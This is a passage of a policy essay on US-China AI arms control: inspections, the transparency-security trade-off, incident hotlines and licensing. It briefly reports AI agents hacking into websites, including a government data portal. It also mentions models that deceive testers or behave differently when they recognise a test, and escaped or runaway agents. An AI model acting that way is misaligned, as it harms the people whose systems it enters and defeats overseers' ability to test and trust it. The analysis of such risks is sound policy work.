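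Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched each side destroy its missiles. Inspectors could also watch a company delete an AI model, but models are so easy to copy that they would have no way of knowing it was the last copy. Training a model, like producing plutonium, requires a large plant full of rare equipment, but a trained model, like a germ, can be copied without one. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends, which could mean within days under a 10^24 cap.

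Inspections of private AI developers would have precedents in nuclear and chemical agreements. The IAEA has inspected commercial power companies for half a century, and the OPCW inspects chemical firms. Companies in countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection. The United States and China could likewise volunteer their AI companies if other countries joined an agreement.

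Rapid technical change is much harder to deal with. The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Suppose instead that this amount fell by two-thirds each year, an arbitrary rate chosen to represent improving AI algorithms. After three years, about 300 grams would be enough for a bomb that had once needed 8 kg, and inspectors would have to look for thefts that had previously been too small to matter. Critics say even the nuclear standards are out of date, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the inspection schedule assumes.

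New START also gave both sides the same ceilings, which they could tolerate because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads. China's arsenal is smaller, and Liang reports that its disarmament ambassador declined in February to join negotiations, saying that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first. A country behind in AI could object to a cap in the same way, because a halt would preserve the leader's advantage. Perkovich warns that a party has a motive to cheat or withdraw when the balance shifts against it after signing, and thinks Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. The balance in AI can change with one model release, much faster than the decades that shift took.

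### Does arms control fail when it matters?

Some critics think that treaties don't restrain hostile states in any field. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that such states arm because of their political aims and ignore limits that get in the way, while the United States complies strictly. In the foreword, Keith Payne adds that the United States comes to value the negotiations for their own sake and so hesitates to act on violations. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control follows peace.

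The timing of the treaties partly supports this view. The first US-Soviet limits on strategic weapons, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means for verification because Moscow rejected inspectors as potential spies. Intrusive inspections were introduced between 1987 and 1997, during the last years of the Cold War and the years after it. Relations later worsened, and Russia refused to resume New START inspections.

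Perkovich replies that arms control can improve political relations as well as depend on them. American and Soviet stockpiles peaked at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and each country now has roughly 4,000 strategic ones. Dodge could answer that the stockpiles would have fallen anyway once the Cold War ended, which can't be tested. The NPT is a better counterexample because governments negotiated it in the middle of the Cold War. They did so because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them, although it helped that the superpowers were mainly restricting other countries.

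*The Purposes of Arms Control* challenges the assumption that hostile states need a reason to cooperate. It distinguishes agreements meant to disarm, to stabilize a military balance, or to gain an advantage over an opponent, and argues that successful treaties have usually served several of these purposes at once. On this account, a government might sign an AI treaty partly because it expected the limits to hurt its rival more. That expectation could be enough to make it sign, but would give it little reason to keep the treaty once the advantage was gone.

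Democracies do not always overlook violations. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk within a year, and complained about the illegal Soviet radar until Moscow agreed to dismantle it. In the INF case, it may have stayed silent to protect intelligence sources rather than the treaty. Perkovich also points out that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, whereas Russia has tended to cheat on them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying with each. An AI agreement could also collapse because a country withdraws, even if no one has built a secret data centre.

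Dodge proposes a "Red Team" inside the US government to guard against wishful thinking about a treaty. It would cost little, and a government that signed an AI agreement would be wise to have such a team. The team would need people who understand training runs well enough to say how a rival might disguise a run as ordinary business, as Russia did with its missile tests.

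## Why do rivals refuse the inspections that would reassure them?

Governments that want limits often refuse to give inspectors wider access, even though such access would have made it much harder for Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union to hide forbidden weapons. The best-developed explanation is the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying can usually also learn things that would help its rival in a war or an arms race, so even a government that is keeping its word can have something to lose by letting them in.

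### A model with two requirements

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't explain by itself why rivals sign so few treaties. Arming is expensive, so both sides would gain from a deal that avoided it, and either could dispel the other's fear by letting it look everywhere. They model a state B that may arm and a state A that may monitor it, while the two divide something worth 1 per period, such as influence over a region. Each period goes as follows:

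1. A offers B a share, or takes a costly action such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly try to arm. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and a success becomes known at once.
4. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability q, which is higher with inspectors.

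Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A rewards it with a larger share. Let d again be the weight of a payoff one period later. N is what B can expect once it has the new weapon, P is what B gets if the deal collapses, and G is what the two sides together gain from the deal. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

d[λ + q(1 − λ)]G ≥ dλ(N − P) − k

The right side is B's expected gain from one period of secret arming, minus the cost. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward, either because the weapon works and everyone sees it or because A catches a failed attempt.

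Suppose d = 0.9, which makes the whole dispute worth 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and works 20% of the time. B could expect 8 if it had the weapon. If the deal collapses, the conflict leaves A with 5 and B with 3 and destroys the other 2, so G = 2. The right side is then 0.8 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44q, so A needs a detection chance of at least 31%. If spies and satellites give A only a 10% chance, the two states need inspectors.

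A deal with inspectors has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the same as before, except that B now risks being attacked or outarmed while its defences are exposed. The security requirement concerns A's temptation. If W is what A could get from a conflict using what its inspectors had learned, then

W + λN + (1 − λ)P − k/d ≤ 1/(1 − d)

A division can satisfy both sides only if what A could get by turning on B, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is no more than the total to be divided. In the example, this means W can be at most 6.1.

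Now suppose that every extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.5 of the value of a conflict from B to A:

| Chance of detection | A's value from a conflict (W) | Detection needed to deter B | Deters B? | Safe for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no inspectors | 5 | 31% | No | Yes |
| 30% | 6 | 43% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 7 | 56% | No | No |
| 70% | 8 | 68% | Yes | No |

The required chance of detection rises because a stronger A would demand a larger share, leaving B with less to lose. At 50%, the inspections meet neither requirement, and no other level meets both. If the same access shifted only 0.1 per 10 points, a 50% chance of detection would be more than enough, and B would be safe.

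In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. But in the repeated game discussed earlier, even certain detection could not deter cheating if the temptation was large enough, because the cheater gained for a full period before the other side could respond. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that little arming happens in each.

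The model's assumption of short periods may not suit an AI pause, because a country that had halted its own research would have to respond to a breach from further behind than if it had never signed. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm, with similar results, but keeps the short periods.

### Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it was also helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. These aims clashed at Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. He lived in them, and a description of his guards would have helped an assassin. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive.

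Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman find that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The Iraqis had good reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

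Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was still hiding them, and the United States invaded in 2003. The trade-off explains Iraq's later behaviour better than its earlier behaviour. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq was concealing most of its biological programme, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. It also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous. If China or the United States turned inspectors away from a data centre, it might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting intelligence work on the same chips.

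### Why the powers limited battleships and little else

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but did not agree on any. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. A navy could have slightly exceeded the tonnage limits unnoticed, but that would have made little difference.

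Armies and air forces were harder to count. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained civilians, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could probably have coped with this, since Allied supervisors had done so in defeated Germany, and even the French admitted that the system had worked.

Britain refused to accept similar inspections at home because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers worried about what both allies and enemies would learn. France relied on a British promise of protection under the Locarno treaty, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

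Another possible explanation is that the powers wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the British and American records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### Three inspections or seven

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The agency tried to work out which side would learn more.

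In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about other matters, including how the visits would work. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

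In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and five of them were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but seismologists can't determine whether either number is enough.

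The Soviet Union mainly feared that inspectors would help the Americans choose targets, according to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Washington, opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was or whether other evidence would reveal the test. Daley, citing the historian Nancy Gallagher, writes that opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban.

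In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they wouldn't want Soviet inspectors in their plants either. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible without inspectors. The satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

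The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but US officials then realised that they couldn't accept this at their own sites and narrowed the proposal to a form of access that revealed much less. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman argue that both sides now considered the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets mild, which made the treaty possible.

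The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Relations between the superpowers were also improving at the time of the INF case, which could also explain the outcome, since a government that feels less threatened will worry less about what inspectors might see.

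### Telling uses apart

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see on the way. The two properties give four combinations:

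| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, satellites: almost no treaties |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Five of the 24 weapons technologies they examined have been in it at some point, and the only arms control treaty reached there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

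The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a complete ban, and that the inspections needed to try might reveal too much about American military satellites.

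Civilian nuclear programmes are also hard to distinguish from military ones, but they are isolated from most other military activity. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage but didn't mention any danger to their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe explain the 1972 missile limits differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. Later the missiles moved into silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch pads, so the Americans no longer needed inspectors to tell the two apart. Both explanations could be right. If Vaynman and Volpe's is even partly right, governments might be able to make a technology easier to inspect by changing where and how they use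 it.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect that attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems. They have in mind military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A cap on training compute is easier to check in one respect, because it applies to both military and civilian models and inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. But they do need to distinguish a large training run from other uses of the chips.

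Distinguishability is high for a large data centre but low for the work inside it. Integration is very high, since one cluster may run commercial products, company research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Counting large data centres is like counting warships, but checking what they compute falls in or near the dead zone. Daley similarly places AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology.

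This classification is crude because it rates each property as either high or low, and only a handful of technologies have been in the dead zone. It is better evidence that governments have struggled with such technologies than that they can't succeed.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley works through a demanding example to see what inspectors would learn from AI data centres. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set size on the chips the agreement covers, and an undeclared run would be a breach. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and data-centre operators to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would decide beforehand which breaches mattered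 and what the consequences would be.

Daley assumes that both governments want this warning, and acknowledges that a leader who expected a lasting monopoly wouldn't want it. Even so, the agreement goes much further than the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these have no verification.

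To confirm the size of a run, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. From the same data, it could infer how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its research. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that any system could do this against a determined state.

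In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman argues that states need "demonstrable control" over what monitors collect. A host can fix a camera's angle and resolution, but it can't check what a human inspector remembers, even if it confiscates the inspector's notes. AI monitoring tools offer little of this control, because a state would find it hard to show a rival what its algorithms can extract from the data without revealing how they work.

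Daley's most worrying claim is that better analysis improves both detection and spying. A single report that a site stayed below the threshold reveals little, but a long series of reports, combined with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, might reveal when a company is preparing its next model. A rival can also store today's reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected country therefore has reason to share less. This makes its rival less certain, so the rival asks for more access, and domestic opponents in either country can point to the remaining doubt. Technically better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder.

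This argument applies mainly to data that a country hands over. Satellite images and other evidence gathered from outside are available with or without a treaty, so better analysis of them improves detection without making the treaty more dangerous to sign. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that small satellites will make agreements more likely and AI monitoring tools will make them less likely. In the numerical example above, raising outside detection from 10% to 31% would make a deal possible without inspectors. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for AI.

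### When the trade-off would be mild

Before governments could accept AI inspections, they would have to keep their most sensitive work away from the sites that inspectors visit. They could require all large training runs to take place in data centres that do no military or intelligence work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly had inspectors watch reactors and centrifuge plants closely but provided no monitoring of military bases. Coe and Vaynman argue that better access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that imperfect monitoring can still be enough. Exempting military data centres would be riskier, because some of them could train a frontier model. Governments would have to keep those sites small or find another way to show what the sites were used for.

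Rivals could reduce the need for inspections by making forbidden activity easier to see. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers might have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because nobody could then have disguised an army's trucks as delivery vans. But the cost to the economy would have been far too high. A ban on all very large computing clusters would be fairly easy to check from space, but it would also stop companies from using them to serve customers.

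At the sites that remained open to inspection, a rival state would have to be able to confirm compliance but learn very little else, even if it tried. Hardware and cryptographic methods might make this possible. A neutral inspectorate could also help, but only if neither side could infiltrate it the way the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Inspections would have to be tolerable to both China and the United States. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, concludes that whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival with more to lose from transparency. China's government is more secretive, so a visit of the same length might expose more that it wants to hide. American companies have more advanced models, so they might lose more from a leak about training methods. RAND also finds that a state can't prove its compliance if it can't see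 what its own AI industry is doing. It recommends domestic compute registers, licences and audits, which would give a government evidence to show a rival.

Finally, the agreement would have to remain useful even if inspectors missed small breaches, as a limit on warheads does when both arsenals are large. An AI agreement could concentrate on training runs far above its threshold, which only a few very large sites could carry out. But as algorithms improved and smaller runs became dangerous, inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary data centres, which hold more secrets unrelated to the agreement, to provide the same assurance.

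## What can the United States and China agree on without checking each other?

Rivals that won't admit each other's inspectors can still make agreements that neither wants to break, which game theorists call self-enforcing. Drivers, for example, keep to the same side of the road even when no police are around, because a driver who switches sides is likely to crash. Self-enforcing agreements are the best argument for starting with cooperation, because they expose few secrets, diplomats can conclude them quickly, and they address an existing danger, AI systems breaking into computers in other countries. The United States and China have begun to make such agreements on AI but have left most of the details open.

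### Why a country would report its own accident

OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking what would happen if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking.

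Suppose American agents broke into a Chinese power company, and Chinese retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm. Without a warning, Beijing has a 10% chance of mistaking the intrusion for an attack and retaliating. A prompt warning cuts this to 2%, but does Washington 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Beijing is sure to notice the intrusion, the expected harm is 10 without a warning and 5 with one, so Washington should warn Beijing even without inspections or the threat of punishment.

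If Beijing has only a 30% chance of noticing the accident, the expected loss from silence is 3, and Washington does better by saying nothing. The break-even point in this example is 50%, though it would be lower if Beijing reacted badly to discovering a cover-up. The incentive to warn is therefore strongest for accidents that visibly cross a border and much weaker for a model that deceives its testers inside a company's laboratory, even though other countries might learn more from that case.

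A warning also has to be believable, since a government that had launched a real attack would call it an accident too. The sender can make the warning more believable by including details the other side can check, such as the addresses of the machines the agents are using and when the company will disconnect them.

### Hotlines and warships

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the original "hotline". Neither leader had to use it, or to tell the truth on it. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were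 shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check the message against what the aircraft did.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That duty to warn makes the agreement a closer precedent for AI than the hotline.

American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided, before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's ships, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement didn't need inspectors because each crew could see what the other was doing. A captain who broke the rules also endangered his own ship and could expect the same treatment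 in return.

Serious incidents became rarer, and the navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement couldn't prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed the American ships' right to sail there.

The United States and China have had a similar arrangement for safety at sea and in the air since 1998. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a November meeting at which the two militaries reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. But China has also suspended such talks in protest. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan,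 and resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the defence chiefs. Communication through an AI channel could stop in the same way, probably during the kind of crisis the channel was meant to handle.

### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussions in that round of trade talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results: a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication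 channel for AI-related incidents.

The two governments described these results similarly but used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry's account still called it AI.

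A bigger gap is that neither government has said what counts as an incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If the threshold is too low, reports of routine hacking will swamp the channel, and if it is too high, warnings will come late. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing matters because an official who can't tell a runaway agent from an ordinary cyberattack can't judge a warning about a runaway agent. The two sides also need to settle whether the sender has to shut the system down and whether the receiver may ask for technical evidence.

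Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would extend that agreement.

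Even Bessent's wording varies. In the interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate an agreement covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

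This promise is only partly self-enforcing. A government already has reasons not to let software start a war, so it gives up little by making the promise in peacetime. During a battle, however, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can act faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or simply approved the machine's recommendation. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

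UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In a new quarrel before that meeting, Washington warned companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations and Beijing accused it of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

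### Companies don't have to tell their governments enough

A government can't use a safety channel to pass on a warning it never received. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that this is a more urgent problem than the channel itself. Some US states require incident reports, but no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and federal bills have stalled. Under a White House agreement, companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but they don't have to report them to a regulator or meet a deadline.

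The main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The American agency also has much more to test, since American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, and it already requires safety tests and protections against loss of control. But it has no specialised central agency for AI safety. Several ministries and regulators share the work, and some of them lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's strongest models or inspect its internal records.

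Lee and Hedlin propose that the United States require testing of frontier models and set standards for outside audits, with an industry body or a government agency choosing and paying the auditors. They propose that China connect the agencies that have authority with the people who have expertise. Each country could take these steps alone and would benefit from them even if the channel failed.

### Where the two governments stand on slowing AI

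The US government opposes international limits on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of it, although he also said people had to watch it carefully. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent describes that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he also wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

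China's leaders talk more about shared risk. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In Washington he had called for joint efforts to prevent misuse. He did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly in either statement. Beijing may be more willing to delay releases, since Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But a company that delays a release can still train the model and use it internally.

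China also has less reason to accept a freeze if it expects to catch up. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Benchmarks cover only released models, so the real gap could be larger.

American export controls on advanced chips make goodwill harder to maintain. Negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) says Washington contradicts itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China.

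The dispute over chip controls didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting, so the controls don't seem to prevent agreements that help both sides. They would probably do more damage to talks on a compute cap. China could easily see a cap proposed by the United States as another way to keep it behind, because the United States already restricts its supply of chips. If Washington lifted the controls to win goodwill and the talks then failed, it would have helped its rival to race.

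### When rivals accept inspectors

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman asks why rivals sometimes accept intrusive monitoring and sometimes settle for exchanging reports. Usually they sign nothing. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She attributes these choices to uncertainty about the other side's intentions, especially when its domestic politics are changing.

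States that expect each other to cooperate can rely on informal restraint. If they begin to doubt each other, they hedge by writing the arrangement down and adding light monitoring. When states expect each other to cheat, they make no agreement. If they become less sure that the other side will cheat, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

A simple calculation can produce both results. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival is honest and −20 if the rival cheats, while open competition is worth 0. Light monitoring costs 1 and halves the damage from cheating. Intrusive monitoring costs 4 and prevents the damage. The average values are then:

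| Chance that the rival is a cheater | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 4 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | 1 | Intrusive agreement |
| 90% | −17 | −9 | −3 | No agreement |

At 50%, the state is far from trusting its rival, but a treaty has become worthwhile. In Vaynman's account, roughly this happened with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted that the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections had weakened Reagan at home. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987.

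Other explanations also fit, including the generally warmer relations of those years. Political upheaval can also make agreement harder, because a government that may soon lose power can't promise much about what its successor will do. Still, the theory implies that Washington and Beijing may only have to become less certain that the other would cheat before they can accept inspections. This answers the common objection that they must trust each other first.

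Trump's party also suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterms, but the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo told Global Times that this hadn't changed Trump's basic approach to China. If Beijing shares his view, the election has done little to create the kind of uncertainty that might lead to an AI treaty.

### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of small agreements hope they will lead to larger ones. At an event covered by China Daily, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested "selective sharing", in which the two countries would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event, proposed technical exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on building closed environments that can contain such models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy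 (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to make a habit of talking.

The Cold War offers some evidence that agreements without verification can help lead to limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement less than two months before the partial nuclear test ban, and the Incidents at Sea agreement one day before their first limits on strategic weapons. But improving relations could have produced all four agreements, and talks on strategic weapons had been going on since 1969. The Incidents at Sea agreement never led to limits on the navies themselves.

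Small agreements may also take the place of larger ones by reducing the pressure for them. Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban. Once testing moved underground, that fear faded, and both superpowers exploded far more bombs underground than they had in the air. Governments didn't conclude a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996. A serious AI accident could similarly create demand for limits, which leaders could deflect by pointing to their new hotline.

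This risk seems small for now because no larger agreement is within reach to replace, whereas in 1963 a complete test ban was close. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. James Lewis, a former negotiator with China, says arms control is the wrong framework at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. The risk would grow if serious talks on a cap began.

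A more basic problem with the trust-building argument is that keeping a self-enforcing agreement is weak evidence of good faith. A government planning a secret training run would also warn its rival about an escaped agent, because it would gain by doing so. Reporting a dangerous failure that the other side was unlikely to discover would be stronger evidence, like the costly signals that can reassure a partner in a stag hunt. In the power company example, this means warning Beijing even when it has less than a 50% chance of noticing.

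Small agreements can be useful preparation even if they create little trust. In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments then required their companies to test models and report the results, the governments would have better warnings to send through the channel, as well as some of the records and trained staff needed to give advance notice of large training runs.

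## Can licences and pledges restrain competing AI companies?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on what developers must do before releasing a system, each would still have to get its own companies to comply. A government can rely on a company's voluntary pledge, have outsiders audit the pledge, or forbid the company to go ahead without a licence. Even under licensing, the regulator depends on the applicant's honesty at almost every step.

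### What a regulator takes on trust

Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations, and a developer plans one three times as large. The process might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the regulator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The developer declares that its run is above the line | It has counted all the computation and hasn't split one run into several |
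| Application | It submits a training plan, a risk assessment and its security measures | It will follow that plan and hasn't left out worrying results |
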